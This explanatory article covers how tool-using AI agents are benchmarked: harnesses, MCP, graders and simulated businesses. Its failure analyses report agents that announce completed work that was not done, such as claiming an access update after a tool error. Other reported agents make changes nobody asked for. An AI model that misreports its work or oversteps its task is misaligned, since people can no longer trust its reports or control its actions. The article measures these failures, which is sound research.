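# Testing AI agents that use outside tools: what benchmarks measure and why results vary

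## How a model is tested with outside tools

An agent benchmark uses a set of practical jobs to measure how well an AI system works with software. It gives the model tools, such as a search service, an order database or a calendar, lets it take many steps, and then checks what it got done, whereas an ordinary language-model test compares the model's answer to a question with a key. Developers publish the percentages when they release a model, and companies read them when they choose one. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, partly because of the model itself and partly because of everything around it.

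A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold. This software gives the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), shows it which tools exist, carries out the tool calls it writes, keeps the conversation history and ends the run. The model and harness together make up the agent, so a score measures the two in combination, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out. The same guide uses "evaluation harness" to mean the separate program that runs the whole test and adds up the results.

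The agent acts on an environment, which consists of the tools, the data they use and often a simulated user (a second language model that plays the customer). A task is one problem set in that environment. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) write a task as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the starting state of the data, g the user's goal, T the available tools, U the rules the simulated user follows and C a list of checks hidden from the agent. Their test software, ThinkingBox, restores b₀ and opens a separate tool session before every attempt, so nothing carries over from the previous one.

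A trial is one attempt at one task. It produces a trajectory, the full record of messages, calls and results, and an end state, the condition of the data when the trial stops. A grader (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the trial passed. A run is one pass through all the tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an imaginary shop and 50 for an imaginary airline, so one task changing from pass to fail lowers the score for a single run by 0.9 percentage points in the shop and 2 at the airline.

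### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop wants to test a support agent using a task with the same parts as one in τ-bench. Order R-2207 contains a kettle and two desk lamps, one black and one white, and the white lamp arrived cracked. The simulated user is instructed to request a refund for the broken lamp and to give its colour only if the agent asks. The agent never sees this instruction. The system prompt contains the shop's policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires the agent to get the customer's agreement first.

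The agent has three tools: `get_order`, `refund_item` and `refund_order`. The model cannot see the code behind them. It sees a description of each, and for `refund_item` the description reads as follows, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_item",
  "description": "Refund one delivered item to the card that paid for it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
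    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "item_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Item ID from get_order, not the product name"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_id"]
  }
}
```

The simulated user opens by writing that a lamp in order R-2207 came broken and that a refund would be nice. The model has no view of the database, so it first writes a request to look the order up:

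```json
{ "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_id": "R-2207" } }
```

A tool call is no more than this, a piece of text in an agreed form. The harness recognises it, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read:

```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Delivered 2026-11-21. K-01 Kettle 38.00; L-01 Desk lamp, black 24.50; L-02 Desk lamp, white 24.50"
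  }],
  "isError": false
}
```

Now the model has a choice to make, because the order contains two lamps at the same price. It could guess, refund both, or ask. In this trial it asks which lamp broke and whether the customer agrees to get 24.50 back on the card. The simulated user answers that it was the white one, and yes. The model writes its second call:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_item",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "R-2207", "item_id": "L-02" }
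}
```

The function marks L-02 as refunded, adds a refund of 24.50 to the shop's records and returns a line of text confirming it. The model then tells the customer that 24.50 is on its way to the card. The simulated user has nothing more to ask and sends a stop signal, which ends the trial.

The grader then checks that the database shows one refund of 24.50 against L-02 and no other change, since a refund on the kettle would be an unwanted side effect. It also checks that the agent's messages include the amount. Both checks succeed, so the trial passes. τ-bench scores trials in a similar way. Its reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that fails either check fails the trial. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass under this rule does not guarantee good conduct, because an agent can make the right change without getting the customer's agreement. In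 the lamp case, an agent that guessed "white" without asking would also pass if it stated the amount.

The same model might fail this task tomorrow, or in somebody else's laboratory. The trial has at least eight places where that could start:

- the tool description, since without the note on `item_id` a model may send "white lamp" in place of L-02
- the harness, which may cut the conversation off after a few steps or leave out part of the policy
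- the simulated user, who may mention the colour in the first message and so remove the difficulty
- chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may ask in one trial and guess in the next
- the service behind the tool, which can time out if it is live and can contain a bug if it is simulated
- the date: if the shop's software reads the real clock, the refund window closes on 21 December
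- leftovers from an earlier trial, if nobody reset the database and the lamp already carries a refund
- the grader, if it searches for "24.50" and the agent wrote "twenty-four fifty".

### MCP and tools written by other people

The JSON in the refund trial follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic explained at the launch that every new data source had until then needed its own custom connection to every AI product. Connecting ten applications to twenty services could take 200 connectors, while a shared standard needs one for each application and each service, or 30 in total.

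The owner of a service writes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers some tools. The AI application, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the host, runs one or more clients that talk to such servers. A client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and input format of every tool. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and passes the result back. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A malformed request or an unknown tool name produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A bad argument, such as "white lamp" for an item ID, should produce an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a text that explains the problem. Clients should show that text to the model so that it can correct the mistake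 and try again. Because this is only a recommendation, a test harness may leave the text out, and the model can then fail a trial over a small mistake.

By July 2026 the main software kits for MCP had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), so benchmark builders already have thousands of tools in a form their harness can read. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connected agents to 11 existing servers, including those for Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance, which provided 133 tools. The agent lists and calls all of them in the same way.

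The tester gives up some control in exchange. The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the server's owner can reword a description or add a tool between two runs. Two servers may also each offer a tool named `search`. A client that combines them should distinguish the two tools, for instance with a prefix, and harnesses that use different prefixes show the model different names for the same tool. The July 2026 version of the protocol also removed sessions. A server that has to keep a shopping basket between calls now returns an identifier, and the model may make a mistake when copying it into each later call.

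MCP covers only how tools are described and called. Whoever builds the benchmark still has to reset the shop between trials, write the customer's part and decide what counts as a pass.

### From single calls to long workflows

The first tests of tool use looked mostly at the individual call. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, built 73 working tools and wrote out 753 correct calls by hand. They counted a model's call as right if it had the same effect on the database as the human one and returned the same result. Small open models of the time got about a fifth right. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares function names and arguments using syntax trees, which requires running no tools and so scales to thousands of functions. To build ToolBench, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, collected 16,464 live functions from an online marketplace and set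 problems that needed chains of calls. They had ChatGPT judge the attempts because the services changed too often for a fixed answer key. API-Bank also had a harder level with several calls in a row. Yao and colleagues noted in 2024, however, that in ToolBench and the early BFCL the user spoke once and supplied all the facts at the start. A test like that would give the agent the order number and the colour of the lamp together, so the model would never have to choose between asking and guessing.

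In 2024, benchmarks moved to simulated worlds with lasting state, where an early mistake stays in the data. τ-bench added the simulated customer, the written policy and the check on the final database. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, passed about 61% of trials on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. AppWorld, from the same year, simulates nine everyday apps, such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, with 457 functions and the digital activity of about 100 fictitious people. The agent works by writing Python code, and the 750 tasks use 9.5 functions on average, according to *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026). BFCL later added multi-step tasks with state. τ-bench is still in use and now has a telecom section, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through a phone repair. τ-bench has been revised, but *J-tau* (2026),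 a Japanese version, reports that some of its tasks remain unsolvable or have no single right answer.

The newest benchmarks combine MCP with longer tasks. When MCP-Universe appeared in August 2025, the best model, GPT-5, completed 43.72% of its 231 tasks, but that result is now out of date. ThinkingBox-Bench, which Li, Ko and colleagues published a year later, tests models in five simulated businesses through MCP-compatible tools. Its 507 tasks require an average of 4.4 to 8.8 actions, depending on the business, and the policies that apply to them run up to 3,684 words. In one type of task, the model refunds part of an order, and the checks include whether any other customer's or item's record changed. The team ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 did best and passed 66.5% of its trials, but it passed all 20 trials on only 47.5% of the tasks. Across the models, many failed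 trials ended cleanly after valid calls that had changed the data, so a test that checked only the form of each call would have missed those failures.

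## Deciding what counts as success

In the lamp refund, the grader checked the database and the message to the customer. Other graders check only the tool call the model writes, only the answer it gives, or only whether the answer contains the points on a list. Each choice passes some trials that a customer would call failures and fails some that a customer would be happy with. The same agent can therefore do well under one definition of success and badly under another.

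### The form of the call

The current version of BFCL, version 4, has 5,106 test items, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. Most give the model one message and some functions, and require one or more calls in return. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that when syntax trees (the calls split into function name, arguments and values) are compared, the arguments can come in any order and the formatting can vary, but every value must have the right type.

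*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that the benchmark's builders wrote some of the prompts and users contributed others. In 1,124 items, none of the functions fits, so the model should call nothing. In one, the task is to find the area of a triangle, but the only function offered calculates body mass index. Models sometimes call an unsuitable function when its wording overlaps with the prompt's. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that one model responded to a question about Texas traffic laws by calling `lawsuit_search`. The three models in that comparison made unwanted calls on 6, 11 and 17 of 240 prompts where no function fit.

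Checking only the call misses what happens after it. Suppose the model in the lamp trial writes the correct refund call, but the payment service times out and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. The trial passes because the call matches the reference, even though the customer gets no refund.

The check can also fail an agent that did the job. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's calls with a single fixed solution for each of 178 tasks, so an agent can fail for making one harmless extra lookup. A stricter score also requires the agent to make calls together or one after another exactly as the solution does. On everyday tasks that need two independent tools, GPT-5 drops from 73.75 to 0.00 under the stricter rule, and o3 from 85.00 to 0.00. The models had made the right calls with the right arguments, but not in parallel, so their users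 would have received the same result, perhaps a little later. Bugs in the checker lower scores too. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that BFCL's checker crashes on one type of nested parameter and marks the whole item wrong, whatever the model wrote.

BFCL now tests more than form. Its stateful multi-turn section has 800 items, and another 665 test memory and web search. A model's scores can differ widely between groups of items, so a BFCL percentage means little unless the reader knows which groups it covers. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the published scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, as 85.0% on single calls written by the benchmark's builders and 36.3% on the multi-turn items. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also notes that a model can score near the maximum on those single calls and still fail the multi-turn items.

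### The final answer

When the task is to find information, the tester can ignore the agent's tool calls and compare its answer with a key. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and BrowseComp both work this way. LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* describes BrowseComp as 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, with short answers that are easy to check against a reference.

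Longer answers need a judge that can recognise the same content in different words. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not to be confused with MCPAgentBench) gives a judge model the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer for each of 600 questions. The judge is told to decide whether the agent's answer meets the user's main need, ignoring formatting and length. The agent can therefore reach its answer by any route. However, the reference answers are fixed, even for time-sensitive questions, so an agent that correctly looks up today's exchange rate can be marked wrong because the rate has changed since the reference was written.

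Guo and colleagues also used only servers that keep no state between questions, because tracking and resetting changes would have made the test hard to reproduce. Checking only the answer is reasonable for such tasks, since there is nothing else to inspect, but it works badly when the agent is supposed to change something. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who wants a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader that reads only the last message may pass this trial.

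### Points on a rubric

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) divides each task's expected answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average. Its 1,000 tasks run against 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. A judge model gives each claim 1 if the answer fulfils it, 0.5 if it partly fulfils it and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the coverage, and a trial passes if its coverage is at least 0.75. The team also recorded one correct series of calls for each task, but uses it only to check that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures.

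Suppose a task asks which of two suppliers sells a part more cheaply, and its four claims are the first price, the second price, the delivery date and the name of the cheaper supplier. An answer that gets the first three right but names the wrong supplier has a coverage of 3/4 and passes, even though it gets the question wrong. If the task had no claim about delivery, the same mistake would give a coverage of 2/3 and the trial would fail. The strictness of the rule therefore depends on how the task's writer divided the answer into claims. The judge also marks only the final answer, so an agent that deleted a file while finding the right facts would still pass.

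The choice of judge also affects the score. Bandi and colleagues had three models grade every task. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Individual agents' scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

### The end state

τ-bench, AppWorld and ThinkingBox look at the data the agent leaves behind. One way to get the target is to take a correct series of calls and replay it from the same starting state, as Zhu and colleagues describe. The grader compares the database at the end of the trial with the one the replay produced, and the agent may reach that state by any route. AppWorld instead uses unit tests, small programs that each check one condition. According to *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), a task counts only if all its tests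 pass. Li and colleagues add that these tests also detect changes the agent had no reason to make.

This kind of grader would catch the empty booking field, the failed refund and the deleted file, as long as it checks the relevant records. But it doesn't check what the agent tells people. If the agent refunds the right amount, 24.50, but tells the customer that 42.50 is on its way, the database will be correct even though the customer has been misled. This is why τ-bench checks the messages separately.

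End-state grading can mark good work as a failure when a task has more than one acceptable outcome. For example, a shop's policy might allow either a refund or a replacement for a broken lamp. If the target end state includes only the refund, an agent fails even if it arranges a replacement that the customer is happy with. Benchmark builders can leave such tasks out, but then the benchmark no longer tests an ordinary part of office work.

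The method also takes a lot of work, because the builders must control every record the agent can touch and write code to check each one. Bandi and colleagues give this work as their reason for scoring claims instead, and note that earlier MCP benchmarks with custom checking programs had fewer than 250 tasks.

### ThinkingBox's 507 workflows

Microsoft built ThinkingBox-Bench with the data company Toloka. The benchmark simulates five businesses: an online shop (98 tasks), a hotel-booking company (104), a car insurer (100), the internal IT desk of an online bank (104) and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm (101). The team started from confidential support cases, kept the structure of the work and invented all the people and records. Its paper does not present the tasks as a representative sample of office work.

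The agent has between 27 and 38 tools, depending on the business. Some only read records, while others change them. Three more tools, which the agent never sees, load the starting records, collect the changes at the end and close the session. Li and colleagues combine the results of the hidden checks into one verdict on the trial:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each c is 1 if the trial meets that condition and 0 if it does not, so a single zero fails the trial, as in τ-bench. In every task, a program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct one, so any difference in the recorded data fails the trial. In 30 tasks a model also answers one or more yes-or-no questions about the agent's final message. In the other 477 the message does not count, and an agent that makes the right changes and then misreports them passes.

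Microsoft's quiet-room example is one of the tasks with a question about the message. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. The customer says only that they would like a quiet room, and gives the booking reference and the details when the agent asks. Written as three separate conditions, success means:

- c₁: the booking contains the request for a quiet room away from lifts and ice machines, and the ticket is solved with the resolution "modification-completed"
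- c₂: every other record is as it was
- c₃: the final message tells the customer that the room depends on availability.

ThinkingBox checks c₁ and c₂ together with one hash comparison, but separating them shows the effect of an extra change. Suppose the same customer has a second booking later in the month.

| What the agent does | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | V | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates the booking and the ticket, and explains that the room is not guaranteed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
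| Does all of that, and adds the request to the second booking too | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Changes nothing, and explains that quiet rooms depend on availability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

The agent in the second row fails because it changed the other booking, which nobody asked it to do. The order of its calls would not have affected the result. Microsoft explains that an agent can look at the ticket first, skip an unnecessary lookup of the customer's profile, or retry a failed read and still pass.

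### Scores by domain

The main measure is pass@1, the probability that a single trial succeeds, averaged over tasks. The table lists it as a percentage for the 14 models that Li and colleagues compare in most detail.

| Model | Shop | Insurer | Hotel booking | Bank IT | Consulting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 62.7 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 54.6 | 65.4 |
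| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.7 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7 | 46.6 | 55.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2 | 50.8 | 61.8 | 41.4 | 51.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.2 | 29.7 | 43.1 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.7 | 25.7 | 35.4 | 13.3 | 34.1 | 33.2 |
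| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6 | 8.3 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| o3-pro | 37.7 | 3.0 | 17.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
| Grok-4.3 | 43.9 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.9 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

Claude Opus 5 ranks first overall but only seventh on hotel bookings, where it passes 50.0% of trials, compared with 80.7% on shop tasks. GPT-5.4 ranks first on bookings with 68.1%, so a hotel company that picked the model with the highest overall score would get a weaker one for bookings. The two models' overall scores differ by 1.1 points, less than the standard error of either. Kimi-K3 ranks first on shop tasks and eighth on bank tasks.

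The shop is the easiest domain on average (58.8%) and the insurer the hardest (33.2%). Li and colleagues suggest that models may know standard shopping procedures better. If that is right, a benchmark set only in a shop overestimates how well an agent will do in other workplaces. Scores can also differ between editions of the same leaderboard. Microsoft's article, which covers 12 models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.9% overall, but the paper lists it at 32.1%.

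### How the trials fail

The verdict is only pass or fail, so the team later used fixed rules to classify the failed trials. Averaged over the 14 models, 79.9% of these were tool-use failures, in which the agent ran into a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup and did not recover. In one, a newly promoted bank employee asked for write access to an admin panel. The tool returned an error because he already had read-only access. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new access and recorded the change in a ticket. Instead, it told him it had updated his access.

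Another 10.3% were wrong state updates, where the tool calls worked but left the data wrong. One agent granted an insurance customer a third payment extension just after reading that she had already had two in twelve months, her maximum. In 7.0%, the agent did not fully resolve the user's request. In one trial, it marked a ticket about an overdue kitchen mixer as solved while the parcel was still stuck.

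The remaining 2.9% were trials in which the agent never made a change the task required. In one, a customer wanted an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and reported its status, and the customer said this solved the problem. But the shop's policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, so the trial failed. Whether that is harsh depends on whether the test is meant to measure success for the customer or for the shop.

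The 79.9% figure comes from rules applied in a set order. The rule for tool use comes first, so a trial with both an unrecovered error and a wrong update counts only as a tool-use failure. Li and colleagues describe the categories as observable signs, not causes. In MCP-Atlas, where an automated diagnosis picks one main type for each failure, 36.7% of failures are tool-related. The rest include misread tasks, wrong conclusions from good data and stopping too early. Because the benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their sorting rules, the two percentages are not evidence that agents handle tools worse in one than in the other.

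In a separate analysis of 121,680 trials by 12 models, Li and colleagues counted the failures that a simpler grader would miss. Of the 79,853 failed trials, 84.9% ended cleanly, with a final message that announced completion and asked nothing further. In 80.9%, the agent had also made at least one call that changes data, and in 67.2% the last tool result contained no error either. The true pass rate was 34%, but if the successful trials also ended cleanly, a grader that checked only for a clean ending would have reported 90%. The database comparison found extra, unintended changes in 43.3% of the failures and missing changes in 25.4%. These results assume that the target database is correct, so an error in a target would count as an error by the agent.

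### All or nothing, or part marks

When an agent must meet every condition to pass, adding conditions lowers its score sharply. If it meets each condition with probability 0.9, and the conditions are independent, it passes 73% of trials with three conditions and 35% of trials with ten. Conditions in real tasks are rarely independent, but scores still fall as a task checks more of them. An agent that scores 35% may be doing nine tenths of the work correctly, and a tester who sees only that score cannot tell it from an agent that gets nothing right in two trials out of three.

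Partial credit preserves that information and makes it easier to see whether a new version of an agent has improved on tasks it still fails. ThinkingBox can use the result of each check as a separate reward when training a model. *Agent-Reflex* describes how ACEBench, a benchmark of tool calls, scores both single steps and whole turns, crediting a turn only if every call in it is correct. The difference between the two scores shows how much small errors lower the score for whole turns.

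Partial credit can reward the wrong behaviour. In the quiet-room table, the agent that did nothing met two of the three conditions, as many as the agent that did everything asked and then altered a second booking. An idle agent always satisfies a condition such as "nothing else has changed". *PluginEval* (2026) counts a request as successful only if the model calls every required tool with the right arguments, so that incomplete answers do not raise the score. AppWorld has a second, stricter measure, which counts a scenario only if the agent completes every task in it.

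The choice of pass mark, such as the 0.75 in MCP-Atlas, can change which agent scores higher. Suppose two agents attempt tasks with four claims each. The first agent gets three claims right in every task. The second gets all four right in half of the tasks and two in the other half. Both have an average coverage, or share of claims they get right, of 0.75. With a pass mark of 0.75, the first agent passes every task and the second passes half. If an answer must be complete to pass, the first agent passes none and the second still passes half.

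Whether to give partial credit depends on how useful partly finished work is. A market summary with nine correct facts out of ten is useful to someone who will check it. A refund on the wrong lamp is worse than no refund, because somebody has to find and undo it. Reports on agents that change records should therefore lead with the all-or-nothing rate and show the pass rate for each condition next to it. They should also list unwanted changes separately, since an average can hide them when most of the work is correct.

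The definition also has to cover trials that break for reasons outside the agent's control. Li and colleagues count API errors and other system errors as failures. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox that reports infrastructure failures separately. If an agent passes 60 of 100 trials and the server crashes in five others, the agent scores 60% when crashes count as failures and 63% when the tester excludes them.

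## Building the tools and the simulated user

After deciding what counts as a pass, a tester has to choose how the agent's tools will work. In the lamp refund example, `get_order` could query a real shop, return a saved answer, or run a small program with made-up orders. The model gets the same tool description in all three cases, but the choice determines whether the tool will give the same result next month and whether the agent can safely change anything.

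| | Live service | Recorded responses | Simulated service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result next month | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes, if code and data stay fixed |
| A call nobody foresaw | Works as in real use | Has no stored answer | Works if the builders programmed it |
| Lasting changes by the agent | Safe only in a test account | Do not show up in later responses | Yes, and the tester can undo them |
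| Messy data and odd errors | Yes | Only those of the recording day | Only those the builders put in |

### Live services

MCP-Universe uses live servers, so its tests include the quirks of real software. Its Yahoo Finance server returns a share price only if the start and end dates differ. Models often entered the same date twice to get a single day's price, which caused an error. A price tool written for a test might well have accepted that call, and the test would not have revealed the mistake.

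Some tasks require facts that keep changing, such as the weather, the number of issues in a GitHub repository or the price of a flight on a future date. Luo and colleagues wrote 84 checking programs for their benchmark. Four check the format of the answer, and 32 compare it with a fixed fact, such as a historical share price. The other 48 fetch the current correct answer when they grade the trial. GPT-5 passed 62% of the checks against fixed facts and 66% of those against live ones, so the changing answers were no harder for that model.

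This kind of grading can mark a correct answer wrong if the price changes between the agent's lookup and the grader's. Grading the answer immediately and accepting a small range of prices both help. The grader will also miss errors in the service's data if it relies on the same service as the agent.

Live services also fail. Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MCPToolBench++*, wrote 1,509 questions for 87 tools from public MCP servers and scored five models on them in two ways. One score compares the form of the model's calls with a reference. The other also requires the calls to run and return the expected result, with five tries per call. Averaged over the five models, the scores in percent are:

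| Type of tool | Right form | Right result when run |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 89.7 | 85.5 |
| Payment | 72.3 | 57.6 |
| Search | 66.5 | 48.9 |
| Maps | 66.5 | 27.4 |
| Finance | 73.2 | 26.0 |
| Browser | 74.7 | 24.4 |

File tools work on the test machine's own disk, and their two scores are close. For the finance and browser tools, the score drops by about two thirds once the calls have to work. Fan and colleagues list some failures that the servers didn't cause, including coordinates out of range, which is the model's mistake, and a browser program missing from the test machine, which is the tester's. They also list timeouts, empty results and lost sessions. Some servers returned a success code with text describing an error, so the team had a judge model read the responses.

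Unreliable servers can also change the ranking of models. On the search questions, Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same for the form of their calls (73.2% and 72.8%). When the calls ran, Claude scored 62.0% and Kimi 36.8%. Fan and colleagues found that the Google search tool failed less often than its competitors, and that Claude picked it more often than the other models did. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from preferring a tool that happened to be working well.

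Rate limits can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the model being tested. A run of 200 tasks with ten calls each sends 2,000 requests, so if the service allows 1,000 a day, the second half of the run fails.

Finally, tools change over time. An owner can rename an argument, return five search results instead of ten, or close the service. Such changes are called tool drift, and they can raise or lower a score even when the model and the tasks stay the same.

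### Recorded responses and frozen collections

So many of ToolBench's 16,464 live functions changed or stopped working that new scores were no longer comparable with old ones. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *StableToolBench* in response. Their server first looks for a stored response to the same call. If it has none, it tries the real function, and if that fails, GPT-4 writes a plausible response from the function's documentation. The invented responses keep the test running, but they can be wrong, or can contradict each other when an agent makes several related calls.

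Storing responses works well for a call such as `get_order`, where there is only one sensible way to ask for order R-2207. It works poorly for web search, because two agents will rarely type the same query. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores the documents instead. Agents answer 830 questions from BrowseComp by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Every query gets a response, the same query gets the same response a year later, and pages that have since published the answers cannot enter the collection.

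A fixed collection also lets the tester change only the search tool. On the same questions and documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings. On the live web, a reader could not tell this 14-point difference from a difference between two models. However, a fixed collection cannot test how an agent handles dead links, slow pages and news from the same morning.

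Recorded tool responses don't work when the agent is supposed to change something. If the agent refunds a lamp and then looks up the order to check, the recording will still show that the order hasn't been refunded. A sensible agent might then try the refund again.

### Simulated services

A simulated service is a program with its own database, so a refund shows up in the next lookup. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven apps, including a messenger, a shop, a flight service and a stock-trading service. These apps have more than 150 tools that depend on one another. For example, to send a message, an agent may first have to find the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and obtain a permission. More than 150 other tools, such as unit converters, keep no data between calls.

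One number, the seed, controls everything random in this world, including the simulated failures and the choice of people, messages and permissions from a large stock of invented ones. Testers can reuse a seed to recreate the same world, or change it to keep the task but vary the people and permissions, so that an agent can't do well just because one set of data suits it.

If the program uses a random seed to choose failures by call number, so that the third and eighth calls fail, an agent that makes one extra lookup will meet them at different points in the task. Two agents tested with the same seed then face different difficulties. Anyone copying this design can avoid this by tying each failure to a particular tool and its arguments.

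Simulated tools can contain bugs that make a task impossible, and a low score will not reveal them. ComplexMCP guarded against this by having three volunteers do the tasks by hand through the same tools, with the same instructions and one attempt each. The volunteers reached 93.61%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 55.31%, so broken tools are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The biggest advantage of a simulation is that the tester can put everything back, as ThinkingBox does before every attempt. The lamp shows why this matters. Suppose an agent refunds the right lamp in 70% of trials, and the tester runs 20 trials without resetting the shop. After the first success, the lamp is already refunded. What happens next depends on the grader:

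- If it looks for a new refund in each trial, every trial after the first success fails. The agent passes at most one trial in 20, or 5%.
- If it only compares the final database with the correct one, every trial after the first success passes, even when the agent does nothing. The expected score is about 98%.

Neither number is close to 70%. Leftover data can also cause smaller problems, such as when the next agent reads an old support ticket that describes the problem. ThinkingBox also keeps the date constant so that the 30-day refund window doesn't close while the benchmark is in use.

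Simulated businesses tend to be simpler than real ones. The database for ThinkingBox's shop has 86 rows in 22 tables, and the largest of the five businesses has 231 rows. A real shop may have hundreds of customers with the same surname. An agent that always takes the first match will seldom choose the wrong customer in the small database, so this habit will rarely lower its score.

### The number and wording of the tools

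The model reads a description of every tool it is offered, including the ones it doesn't need. In MCPToolBench++, a description averages 288 tokens (words or parts of words), and the descriptions of all 87 tools total about 25,000. ComplexMCP's full list is about 30,000 tokens. The harness sends the list again at every step, so in a trial with 11 rounds of tool calls, the model receives about 360,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Providers charge less for repeated text, but the model still has to pick from the whole list each time.

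Luo and colleagues tested how extra tools affect scores. In their main experiment, each task came only with the servers it needed. They then connected seven servers with 94 tools for every task. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 22.22% to 11.11% on map tasks, and GPT-4.1's fell from 23.08% to 15.38% on browser tasks and from 40% to 35% on financial tasks. All three scores fell, but only by five of 45 tasks, three of 39 and two of 40, so chance could account for some of the drops.

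The wording of tool descriptions also matters, especially when two tools do the same job. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited tool descriptions without changing what the tools do. Some edits made GPT-4.1 use a tool more than ten times as often as it did with the original description. This does no harm if the competing tools are equally good, but if one fails more often, as with the search tools above, a few words in a description can shift the score.

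Because descriptions often leave out a tool's quirks, Luo and colleagues also let models try the tools freely before the test. GPT-4.1 then solved three more browser tasks but did not improve on financial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved three more financial tasks but got worse at browser ones. Unfamiliarity with the tools probably lowered these models' scores somewhat, but practice did not reliably raise them.

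### When the set of tools grows

Companies keep adding tools to agents they already use. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can still do its old tasks after such additions. The "harness" is the set of tools, skills (written step-by-step procedures the agent can look up) and helper agents available to the agent. Each helper agent is in charge of one kind of record or software. The researchers took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and released the tools, skills and helpers in three to six stages, starting with the ones that most tasks need. Each task enters the test at the first stage where everything it requires is available, and it stays the same as more tools, skills and helpers are added. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task.

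The measure is called backward transfer, or BWT. Let nᵢ be the number of tasks that enter at stage i, Pᵢ,ᵢ their pass rate at that stage, and P_T,ᵢ their pass rate at the last stage, T. Then

BWT = Σ nᵢ (P_T,ᵢ − Pᵢ,ᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

where the sums run over all stages except the last. A negative value means that the agent has lost tasks it used to pass. Suppose 20 tasks enter at the first stage with a pass rate of 50% and end at 40%, while 10 tasks enter at the second stage and stay at 30%. BWT is (20 × −10 + 10 × 0) / 30, or −6.7 percentage points. Ke and colleagues report relative changes. The 30 tasks had an average pass rate of 43.3% when they entered, so a loss of 6.7 points is a relative loss of about 15%.

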